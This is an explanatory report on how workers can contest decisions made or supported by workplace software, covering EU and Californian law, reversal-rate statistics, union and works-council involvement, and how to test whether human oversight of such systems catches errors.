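The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state and from collecting data on workers when they are not working. Privacy International, a campaign group, argues more broadly that platforms should collect only the data the work requires. That rule would affect many products already on the market. The Progressive Post's *Algorithmic management in Europe* (2025) lists tools that capture workers' heart rate, posture, sleep patterns and brain activity.

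Collecting less data can also deprive a worker of evidence. The courier's location at 19:31, two streets from his last customer, supports his claim that he had just finished his round. If the platform kept no location data, he would have only his word and perhaps a customer's message. A sensible rule would be to keep location data until the deadline for disputing an entry has passed, then delete it.

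## Contesting a decision and having a person review it

The suspended courier who finds three false late deliveries in his record still needs someone to correct them and reopen his account. The case reaches the reviewer already decided, and agreeing is quicker than investigating, as it is for any worker given a recommendation. She may also be looking at the same record that caused the mistake. Unless the procedure changes some of these conditions, the platform will just repeat its original decision.

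### A review step by step

1. Notice. The platform tells the courier what it decided, when the decision takes effect and how to ask for a review. If the app simply stops offering him work, he may put it down to a quiet week and never ask.
2. Reasons. He receives the entries behind his score and the rule that turned them into a suspension. A message that he "breached reliability standards" gives him nothing specific to answer, so he can only insist that he is a good courier while the reviewer looks at the same score again.
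3. The worker's evidence. He sends the customer's message of 19:27 thanking him for the food. For this he needs a few days and a form that accepts attachments, not a drop-down list of excuses that omits lost signals.
4. A new reviewer. Someone who did not make the first decision looks at the case, because the person who made it would have to admit a mistake. A colleague with the same manager and the same targets is only slightly more independent.
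5. Fresh evidence. The reviewer checks at least one source that did not feed the score, such as the customer's message. On the original screen she would find three deliveries at 19:31 and confirm that they were late.
6. Power to reverse. She can reopen the account herself. If she can only recommend this to the team that suspended him, that team decides the appeal against itself. And if her manager questions every reversal but no refusal, she will learn to refuse.
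7. A deadline. The platform answers by a fixed date and reopens the account if it misses that date. Without this, it can reject a complaint by ignoring it.
8. Repair. He gets back his account, his points and the earnings he lost. A reviewer who reopens the account but leaves the false entries in place has achieved little, since his score is still 76 and the software may suspend him again the next day.
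9. Correction of the system. Someone finds out why the server gave three deliveries the same time, and looks for other couriers with the same problem. Otherwise the platform keeps making the mistake and corrects it only for those who complain.

A new reviewer who sees only the original record may miss false entries in it, but employers may be tempted to skip fresh evidence because checking it takes longer. Suppose a platform wrongly suspends 100 couriers, 80 because of false entries and 20 because an employee misjudged a correct record, and all of them ask for a review. A second employee who sees only the record might correct half of the misjudgements and none of the false entries, so 10 couriers would get their accounts back. If she also checks the couriers' own evidence, and this exposes three quarters of the false entries, another 60 would get theirs back. If each review then takes 20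 minutes instead of two, the 100 reviews take 30 hours longer, or half an hour for each additional courier reinstated.

A worker whose account is suspended loses income while waiting for a review. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement on platform workers' rights, cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux. They worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, or at most about €250 a week. A two-week suspension would cost such a courier up to about €500, and a later payment would not help with that month's rent. Unless the courier is accused of something dangerous, the platform could leave the account open until the review is over.

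### Article 22 and what counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions and contains the EU's general right to human review. If a company justifies such a decision by a contract or by the person's consent, it must let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The company normally has a month to respond to a request. The GDPR does not explicitly require the reviewer to look for new evidence.

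The courier has this right only if nobody took part in the first decision. If software suspended him by itself, he can demand that a person review the case. But if an employee clicked "confirm", the platform can argue that a person has already reviewed it. He may therefore lose his review because of an employee who approves everything and gave him no protection.

Courts and regulators have tried to prevent token human review. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as the decision itself, and judges in Amsterdam were not persuaded by Uber's account of its reviewers in Kraków. In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

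In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on more practical guidance about meaningful human intervention. Its draft draws organisations' attention to working conditions, such as time pressure and screens that are hard to interpret. This focus makes the standard easier to test, because an inspector can measure the time spent on each case but not how seriously an employee thought about it.

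A platform that meets the standard by having employees properly examine every suspension makes better decisions, but Article 22 then doesn't apply to those decisions. A courier whom a careful employee has wrongly suspended therefore has no right to a review under that article.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. A company that uses a contract to justify an automated decision must now show that the decision is necessary for that contract, and regulators have read this requirement strictly. Automation is hard to call necessary if a less intrusive method, such as having an employee decide, would work. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. People would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

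The United Kingdom has already moved further in this direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, keeps the tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Software may make most other significant decisions alone if the organisation informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation which cases have such involvement.

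Both reforms replace some human judgement before a decision with a right to ask for it later. That right helps only people who use it. Suppose software would wrongly suspend 100 couriers. An employee who checked the cases first would prevent 60 of the suspensions, but only 12 of the 100 couriers would request a review afterwards. Even if all 12 win, review corrects 12 mistakes instead of 60. But if the employee would have clicked "confirm" every time, the couriers lose nothing and gain a right to contest.

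### The Platform Work Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, avoids the main weakness of Article 22. Its rules on explanation and review cover any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't escape them by having an employee click "confirm". They apply to the self-employed as well as to employees, except that workers who count as "business users" under a 2019 regulation on online marketplaces have to use that regulation's complaint procedure instead.

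Three articles of the directive build on one another. Under Article 9, the platform must tell the courier in writing, by his first working day, which systems it uses, what kinds of data they take into account, how much weight the main factors have and on what grounds it may suspend him. It must inform him again before any change that affects his working conditions, and give him a detailed version if he asks. Job applicants must receive similar information before recruitment starts. These disclosures don't include the courier's own data, so he still needs his right of access under the GDPR to see it.

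Article 10 requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee the systems. They must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this work. Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so software could not lawfully have suspended the courier by itself.

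Under Article 11, he can then contest the suspension. The platform must give him written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and name a contact person with whom he can discuss the facts. If he asks for a review, the platform must send him a precise, substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must rectify it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or no longer using it.

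This covers much of the nine-step procedure, but Article 11 doesn't require a new reviewer or fresh evidence, and it doesn't keep the courier's account open while he waits. The reviewer's own protection is also less clear. Article 10 bans retaliation against staff who oversee and evaluate the effects of automated decisions. Article 11 requires the contact person to have competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention protection from dismissal. A national law could close this gap by extending the ban to cover everyone who answers complaints.

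The time limits can also conflict. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and he asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply. But if the suspension infringed his rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks of making the decision, by 15 March. A platform that takes the full time to reply would miss the deadline for the remedy.

The enforcement rules are stronger than those of many employment laws. Data protection authorities can fine platforms that break the rules on algorithmic management up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Courts can order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential material. If a worker establishes facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

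### Most member states missed the deadline

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive. Only four of the 27 did so, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, as the Hungarian news site 444 reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. At the end of November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

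The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin whose platform ignores his request for a review therefore has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for adopting the EU's whistleblower rules late. Human Rights Watch suspects some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the directive. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

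A late law may also weaken workers' rights. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warned that the Czech government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection elsewhere in employment law. A government may not cite the directive as grounds for lowering the general protection that platform workers already have, but the directive does not stop it from weakening other workers' rights in the same bill.

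Even full adoption would leave out most people managed by software. A warehouse worker or hospital nurse with an ordinary employer is not a platform worker, even if an algorithm closely times her work. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management for all workers. It wanted people to make the decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline, and workers to be able to get an explanation and a review. Parliament cannot start legislation itself, so this depends on the Commission. The International Labour Organization's Convention 193, adopted in June 2026, would not cover workers with ordinary employers either, because it is limited to the platform economy.

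### California's SB 947

California's SB 947 regulates the check before a decision takes effect and gives workers little help afterwards. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

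In an example from the National Law Review, software reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that he was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to discipline him.

That reviewer found the error because she looked beyond the timecards, which the law doesn't require. It lets her corroborate the output either with other information, such as personnel files or interviews, or with the data that produced it. A reviewer of the courier's case could lawfully compare his score with the server's record, see three deliveries at 19:31 and call the suspension corroborated. The signed version of SB 947 doesn't require an independent investigation. Earlier versions did, which is why Khan, writing in August 2026, described the bill as one that would make reviewers gather their own evidence.

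When the employer announces a decision based primarily on software, it must give the employee a separate written notice. The notice must say that the employer relied primarily on a system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom the employee can contact. The employee may also request the description of their data. But the employer doesn't have to hear the employee's evidence or reconsider the decision. The contact person only has to provide information, and the required human check is already over when the employee receives the notice.

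The 2025 bill with the same nickname, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would at one stage have given workers a real appeal. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), the July 2025 version would have given workers 30 days to appeal against discipline, dismissal or deactivation (closing a platform worker's account). The appeal would have had to be decided within 14 business days by someone who had not taken part in the decision and had the power to overturn it. If the worker won, the employer would have had 21 business days to put things right. It would have had to reinstate a dismissed worker and erase a disciplinary action from the record.

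| | SB 7 in July 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before the employer uses a system | Yes | No | No |
| Human check | Reviewer's own investigation | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly with the same data |
| Worker's data | Access and correction | Copy of the last 12 months | Description |
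| Appeal to a new reviewer | Yes | No | No |

According to the California State Assembly, amendments removed the appeal while the Assembly was considering the bill, so Newsom's veto in October 2025 was not a rejection of appeals. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces his veto message. He objected that employers would have had to send notices about "even the most innocuous tools", and that the bill would have stopped them from using customer ratings as a system's main input. The first objection has some force, because workers who receive a notice about every piece of software may stop reading the notices. But it would not have been a reason to remove the appeal, which applied only to workers against whom a serious decision had already been made.

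Business groups still opposed SB 947 because of its compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. Uber and Lyft also opposed it. The signed version no longer covers contractors, who include most app-based drivers in California, so it doesn't help the state's couriers, although it would otherwise suit their situation well.

Some of them may benefit from separate California Privacy Protection Agency regulations, which SB 947 leaves in force. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software make significant decisions about work without human involvement must generally let people opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But like Article 22, these rules do not apply if someone who understands the output and can change the decision takes part in making it.

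### What "primarily" leaves out

SB 947 does not define "primarily". The law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *California set to restrict AI use in the workplace* that the 2025 bill had the same problem, leaving employers without clear guidance on where "primarily" ends and "solely" begins. The lower boundary of "primarily" matters more for workers, because below it the employer owes them no corroboration, notice or description of their data.

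Suppose software at a company with 2,000 employees flags 20 whose pace has dropped. A manager reads their files, finds careless paperwork or late arrivals in eight of them, and disciplines those eight employees. She can truthfully say that she relied on the files. But if 40% of the other 1,980 files contain similar faults, then 792 more employees escaped discipline because nobody read theirs. The software therefore determined who was disciplined for these common faults, even though it did not supply the stated reason.

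Software can also influence a decision through people. A manager may give a worker a poor evaluation after months of looking at a dashboard that ranks the worker near the bottom. If the employer dismisses the worker because of that evaluation, it may claim to have relied on the manager's judgement. Under the law, the evaluation could even count as corroboration of the software's output, although it partly repeats that output.

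SB 947 does help with these problems by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone proves in a legal proceeding that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have a reason to record how they reached each decision. But only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, so workers cannot sue under it, and an employee who received no notice may not know there is anything to report. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage, though a court can order further remedies.

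An early version of the bill avoided much of the difficulty by requiring notice whenever an employer used a system to "assist" in such a decision. Employers would have had to send more notices, but only to people they were disciplining or dismissing.

### What reversal rates show

Reviewers may overturn most contested decisions even when most decisions overall were right, because people contest only some decisions and those may not be typical. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 81.7% of the denials that were appealed.

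Out of every 1,000 denials, then, about 117 led to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Nobody reconsidered the other 883 denials. Even if every reversal counts as a mistake and every failed appeal as a correct denial, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on how many of those 883 were wrong.

| Wrong denials among the 883 without an appeal | Wrong denials among all 1,000 |
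|---|---|
| None | 96 (10%) |
| One in ten | 184 (18%) |
| Half | 537 (54%) |
| The same share as among appeals | 817 (82%) |

The last row assumes that people appeal at random, but as with UnitedHealth's denials, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, though, so the true figure is probably well above the first row's minimum.

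To find out, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this with a random sample of 250 denials of advance approval that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. In 13% of them, the request met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurer should probably have approved it. The sample is small and older than KFF's data, and 13% is far below 82%, but it is still a serious failure. If the same share applied to the 3.2 million denials of 2023, more than 400,000 would have been wrong.

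The reversal rate alone doesn't show whether the original decisions were sound. An insurer may be right to refuse a request that lacks a scan, then reverse the refusal when the doctor sends the forgotten scan with her appeal. A wrong denial can also survive an appeal if the reviewer sees the same incomplete file and repeats the mistake. A platform that reverses 2% of its suspensions might have excellent software, or it might have reviewers who approve suspensions without checking them.

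Employers who use the reversal rate as a target could make their procedures worse. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong, and its reviewers always decide correctly. If appealing takes a 12-page form, perhaps 50 people appeal and 40 of them win, so the reversal rate is 80%. If appealing takes one click, 300 might appeal and 150 might win. The rate falls to 50%, although the insurer corrects almost four times as many mistakes.

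## Workers' collective say over which systems are used and how

A courier who wins his appeal gets his account back, but the platform still deducts 4 points for each late delivery and still suspends anyone with fewer than 80. He had no part in setting those numbers, and contesting his own case won't change them. The nurse on the advice line is in a similar position. By the time she decides whether to override a score, other people have already chosen:

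- whether to buy the system at all;
- what it optimises, for instance shorter calls or fewer missed heart attacks;
- which data it collects about callers and about her;
- where the threshold for an alert lies;
- how many calls each nurse has to handle;
- when to switch it off.

Choices about which systems to use and how to use them apply to everyone doing the job, so a manager can't make them differently for one nurse who objects. Workers can influence these choices only as a group, and usually only before the system is in place. Kaiser's nurses could petition against the tool that rated their tone of voice, but they had no guarantee that anyone would read the petition.

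### What an alert threshold does to a ward

A hypothetical ward has 30 patients and six nurses on each 12-hour shift. Once a shift, software scores every patient's risk of suddenly getting worse. A nurse needs 12 minutes to respond to an alert. Over 100 shifts, 60 patients get worse.

| Score that triggers an alert | Alerts per shift | Nursing time per shift | Patients flagged, out of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
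| 60 | 1.5 | 18 minutes | 30 |
| 40 | 4.5 | 54 minutes | 42 |
| 20 | 12 | 144 minutes | 54 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 helps nurses find 12 more patients and takes 60 extra hours of their time over the 100 shifts, or 5 hours per additional patient. Lowering it again to 20 helps them find another 12, but takes 12.5 hours for each. The nurses take those hours from other work, such as giving medicines on time. If they are so busy at the lowest threshold that they respond to only a random half of the alerts, they find 27 of the 60 patients, fewer than the 42 they would have found by responding to every alert at a threshold of 40.

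At the lowest threshold, alerts take up a fifth of one nurse's shift. A manager who sets the threshold will hear about patients the software missed, but perhaps not about late medicines, which nurses know more about. Mayo (2026), in *Pittsburgh nurses are fighting for better staffing ratios*, cites a 2025 study that found that nurses' own sense of how busy they were predicted missed care better than the number of patients or the estimated care those patients needed. An agreement could use nurses' knowledge by requiring the hospital to raise the threshold or add staff whenever a ward averages more than, say, five alerts per shift.

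### What each instrument compels an employer to do

| Instrument | What the employer must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell workers or their union before the system starts | Start it as planned |
| Consultation | Share information and consider comments before deciding | Reject every comment |
| Collective bargaining | Negotiate in good faith | In the US, usually impose its last offer after a deadlock |
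| Co-determination | Get the workers' representatives to agree, or win before a neutral body | Decide alone on matters outside the list in the law |
| Joint committee | Meet regularly and answer questions | Ignore the advice, unless the committee has a vote |
| Trial period | Run the system for a limited time and measure agreed results | Keep it, unless the agreement says that it ends by default |
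| Clause on overrides or job loss | Follow the rule or face a formal grievance | Argue that the clause doesn't apply |

Notice is the most common legal requirement and the weakest. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but don't have to take their response into account. The Platform Work Directive goes further and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives.

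A trial is more useful if the hospital and the nurses agree in advance on what would count as failure. The ward could test the threshold of 40 for 90 days and record alerts, missed patients and overtime. If the software then continues unless someone objects, the nurses have to make the case against it, probably with data that only the hospital holds. If continuing requires both sides to agree, the hospital has to justify keeping it.

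### German works councils

German employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council is separate from a trade union and represents all employees in the workplace except senior executives. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" to include any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

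That reading covers much software that nobody bought for surveillance. A sepsis alert system is meant to monitor patients, but it can also monitor nurses if it records who dismissed an alert and how fast. The works council could then insist on rules for these records, for example that managers may use them to improve the software but not to discipline anyone.

If the two sides can't agree, either can call in a conciliation committee, whose decision is binding. The committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, who votes if the others are deadlocked. The council therefore can't block a system forever, but it can go to court to stop an employer that starts using one without an agreement or a committee decision.

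A works council may not have anyone who can judge a machine-learning model. It can bring in an expert at the employer's expense, but it used to have to show that it needed one. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the choice of expert and the cost.

Co-determination has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer had no access to the data and so could not use it to monitor anyone. A council may also have only a right to information and consultation if a system records nothing about staff, even if the system doubles their workload. Public and church-run hospitals have separate rules.

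### Clauses in American union contracts

In the US, workers get comparable rights mainly through union contracts. Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center has compiled technology provisions from more than 500 of them. In Technically's *automation meets arbitration*, she said that agreements increasingly set rules for particular systems rather than for "technology" in general.

Some of these clauses limit what the employer may do with data. The delivery company UPS, for example, may not dismiss a driver solely because of GPS data unless the driver was intentionally dishonest. Other clauses let the employer automate but require it to compensate workers who lose their jobs. Since 2023, large Las Vegas casinos have had to pay $2,000 per year of service to workers whose jobs they eliminate because of new technology.

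Clauses on adoption apply earlier in the process. Management at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, must notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Contract language on AI from the education union ISEA (2026) includes a joint committee of staff and management, and defines transparency as open disclosure of how a system works, how it reaches decisions and what data it uses. A ward committee with a right to such disclosure could ask for the threshold table above.

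American unions usually enforce such clauses through arbitration, in which both sides accept the ruling of an outside expert. Journalists at Politico went to arbitration after management introduced AI reporting tools that made errors. The arbitrator found that management had broken the union contract, according to Allwork.Space, but readers had already seen the errors. Politico later dismantled the tools.

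Bargaining can also replace legislation. SB 947, California's law on discipline and dismissal by software, makes an exception for certain union contracts.

### The layoffs at Montefiore

On 10 January 2026, nurses at several New York hospitals began a strike that lasted 41 days. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that their new three-year contract included safeguards against AI. Months later, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 of these nurses, which the union says broke the contract.

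The 12 worked in utilisation review, using patients' records to show insurers that treatment was medically necessary. They were the hospital's counterparts to the reviewers at insurers such as Cigna. According to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), they returned from the strike in February and had to start using software from Datavant, which shortens the process of sending information to insurers. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, had worked at Montefiore for almost 40 years. She and her colleagues assumed the software was meant to clear the backlog from the strike, but they had to keep using it after the backlog was gone.

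On 6 May a union representative told the nurses that the hospital planned to eliminate all 12 positions. They received 45 days' notice and lost their jobs in early July. Shuler says this was not proper notice.

Montefiore called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and denied that the software had replaced anyone. It described the software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. It did not address whether the program uses AI, though Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website.

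An arbitrator would have to decide whether the contract's safeguards cover this software and whether the software caused the layoffs. The hospital's use of the word "nonclinical" could matter a great deal to the first question. Sending a file to an insurer is paperwork, but arguing that a patient needed another night in hospital takes clinical knowledge, and Shuler said her job often involved complex discussions about medication changes and discharge planning.

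The best evidence of whether the software replaced the nurses would be who does their work now. If the department handles as many cases as before and nobody else has taken over the nurses' tasks, the software probably replaced them. If the hospital moved the tasks to another office, the union's case is weaker, although software may have made the move possible.

Future contracts could make such disputes easier to settle by covering any software that takes over a member's tasks, so that nobody has to argue about what counts as AI. They could also presume that new software caused any layoff in the same department within a year of its introduction, unless the employer proves otherwise. Employers would object that they sometimes have to cut jobs for unrelated reasons, but they have the records to prove it.

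### The Allegheny General contract

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract on 26 October 2026, eleven days after 99% of voting nurses had authorised a strike. According to Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, the contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. In a statement welcoming the contract, the hospital's owner, Allegheny Health Network, cited a commitment to competitive pay and benefits but did not mention AI.

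The nurses' main concern was staffing. CBS News' *Allegheny General Hospital nurses vote to authorize strike, plan informational picket* (2026) reports that they wanted the hospital to staff for its actual number of beds instead of its projected number of patients. The hospital had budgeted for 395 patients a day in 2024 and 417 in 2026, and the union said admissions had exceeded the projections. A nurse can't reverse the decision to staff by forecast during her shift, however well she judges each patient.

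Staffing ratios belong in an agreement on AI because employers may want to employ fewer nurses when software saves time. Suppose a hospital has 40 patients and one nurse for every four, and a vendor promises that its software will save each nurse a fifth of her time. The hospital could give each nurse five patients and employ eight nurses per shift instead of ten. If the software saves only half the time promised, the nurses have to make up the difference. A fixed ratio prevents this, and any time saved goes to patients. But it also gives the hospital less reason to pay for software that does save time.

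Protection for clinical judgement is harder to put into practice, because a general promise doesn't specify what happens after a disputed override. If the contract lets a nurse take her case to arbitration, an arbitrator chosen by both sides would decide whether management had punished her for using her judgement or for negligence. The vetoed AB 2575 would have had California's Labor Commissioner decide this instead.

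### What overseers design for themselves

An employer can also involve workers in design without giving them any legal rights. Faas and colleagues did this in their study of people overseeing an AI that graded student tests. They worked with 12 people who had graded tests before, in four groups of three that each met twice for two hours. In the first session, participants oversaw the grading, wrote down how they had done it and sorted their needs into themes. In the second, they collected ideas and built a paper model of the screen they wanted.

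Their four main needs were to know exactly what their job was, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its grades, to contribute something worthwhile, and to exchange views with other overseers and with the AI.

Two groups chose to give themselves less direct control by leaving out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade and keeping only one for finishing the whole task. They did this because most participants had begun by regrading every test, and one said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old habits. One of the two groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. A manager designing the screen alone might well have put an "accept" button beside every grade as proof of oversight.

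Participants also cared about which errors they were looking for. One who searched for undeserved points felt bad about taking them away from students. Another, who tried to save students from failing because of the AI's mistakes, had a better experience. Several groups wanted to filter the tests to start with those where the AI was least confident or a student had narrowly failed.

Some features that overseers want will not improve oversight. One group added a chatbot with a human name, and another added a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. Faas and colleagues warn that human-like features may make people rely on an AI too much.

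The participants were students and researchers aged 20 to 32 who oversaw the AI only briefly, and nobody built or tested their designs. The study's organizers had also fixed the workload before asking participants what the screen should look like. A hospital could similarly let nurses redesign an alert but not let them discuss how many patients each nurse has.

### Does participation improve outcomes?

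The most direct evidence on union contracts is an early 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members, reported in Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Equitable Growth, 2026). About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or monitoring. The most common provision was a notice requirement, which 23% reported. Between 12% and 18% reported each of the others, such as a right to correct data or dispute a decision. Another 42% didn't know whether their contract had any.

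Members who reported such provisions were more likely to say they understood the tools and had meaningful input into technology at work. Input was linked to provisions for notice, explanation, data access and data correction, but not to limits on data collection or a right to dispute decisions. A possible reason is that workers may never notice data their employer doesn't collect, and may never need to dispute a decision.

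The survey can't show that the provisions caused the difference. Workers who follow union affairs may both know their contract better and feel more influential. Members' knowledge of their contracts also seems unreliable. A provision was reported by 51% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier but only 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025, even though unions have been paying more attention to these tools. About a quarter of all members said they understood the tools but had no influence over technology at work.

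Other evidence is similarly indirect. In an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing workers, published in 2023, those whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions. Consultation may not be the cause, since considerate employers may both consult more and buy better tools. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed stronger studies of worker representation and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. These findings count against fears that representation ruins companies, but the studies were not about AI.

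None of this research measured whether nurses with a say over a system catch more of its errors or whether their patients do better. The case for participation is currently more modest, that workers know things about workload and faulty data that buyers and designers need.

### Delay, vetoes and missing representatives

Negotiations may harm patients by delaying a useful system. If a system would prevent one death a month, six months of talks would lead to six avoidable deaths. But buyers often don't know in advance whether a system works. The Epic Sepsis Model missed most sepsis cases, so hospitals would have lost little by spending six months asking for local results. Setting a deadline for talks and trying the system on a few wards in the meantime would reduce the harm whether or not it works.

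Staff could also use their power to block a tool that helps patients but threatens their jobs. The AI support in the Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers with less reading by radiologists, so radiologists who feared for their jobs would have had a reason to oppose it, and the women being screened would have had no say in the decision. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, reports that National Nurses United is more critical of AI than most American unions. The union accepts that AI could help nurses, but wants hospitals to hire more of them instead of treating software as an answer to shortages. Better staffing may well help patients, but it also serves the union's members, so a hospital shouldn't treat the union's view of a tool as neutral evidence.

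This is a good reason not to give staff an unlimited veto over clinical tools, but a weaker reason to exclude them from decisions about workload, monitoring and job loss, where they have legitimate interests of their own. The German system roughly follows this division, and a neutral chair can overrule either side.

The most serious limitation is that most workers have no one negotiating for them. Unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025, according to Axios, and only 1.1% in finance. German works councils exist in fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces, though those workplaces are mostly large and employ roughly two in five private-sector workers. Gaps also exist where monitoring is common. Hertel-Fernandez found that the sectors where many workers reported automated management, such as retail and transport, were generally not those where union members most often reported contract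 provisions on it.

Employers without a union can run workshops or ask staff for comments. In the US, however, federal labour law forbids employers to dominate a labour organisation, which can include a staff committee that management sets up to negotiate working conditions. A hospital without a union can therefore ask its nurses what they think of an alert threshold, but it could break the law by creating a committee of nurses to bargain over how many alerts they must handle.

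## Testing whether oversight works and keeping the skill it needs

Someone has to check whether the people who oversee a system catch its mistakes, whatever rights a law or union contract gives them. The override rate is the easiest figure to look up because the software usually records it.

### What an override rate can hide

Suppose reviewers at two insurers have the same override rate of 3%, or 30 of every 1,000 recommendations. At insurer A, the software is wrong in 30 cases and the reviewers catch all of them. At insurer B, it is wrong in 150 cases, and the reviewers catch 15 of those but also reverse 15 correct recommendations. Insurer A ends up with no wrong decisions and insurer B with 150, the same number it would have had without reviewers.

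A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous, since the system may be poor or the staff may distrust a good one. A change in the rate over time is ambiguous too. For example, radiologists in one hospital system came to reject a smaller share of an AI's blood clot findings.

Researchers have often relied on similar figures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether participants were right to agree or to change their answer. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't help much either, because they may trust one that is wrong or follow one they distrust when they have no alternative.

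A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If overrides on a ward fall from 8% to 2% in the month the hospital introduces a form for them, the form is probably the reason. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator, together with audits of how well clinicians work unaided, but acknowledges that both need validation.

### Four facts about each case

A proper test of oversight needs four facts about each case: what the person judged before seeing the output, what the system recommended, what the person finally decided, and what the correct answer was.

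Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why the initial judgement matters. If a doctor follows wrong advice and misses a cancer, she may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the advice, or she may have been about to miss the cancer anyway. We can tell which happened only if we know her initial judgement.

To save time, an employer could pick a random sample of cases, say one in 20, and ask workers for their own judgement in those cases before showing them the AI's advice. The sample would be slightly unrepresentative, because people who have already committed to an answer follow advice less often than those who see it from the start.

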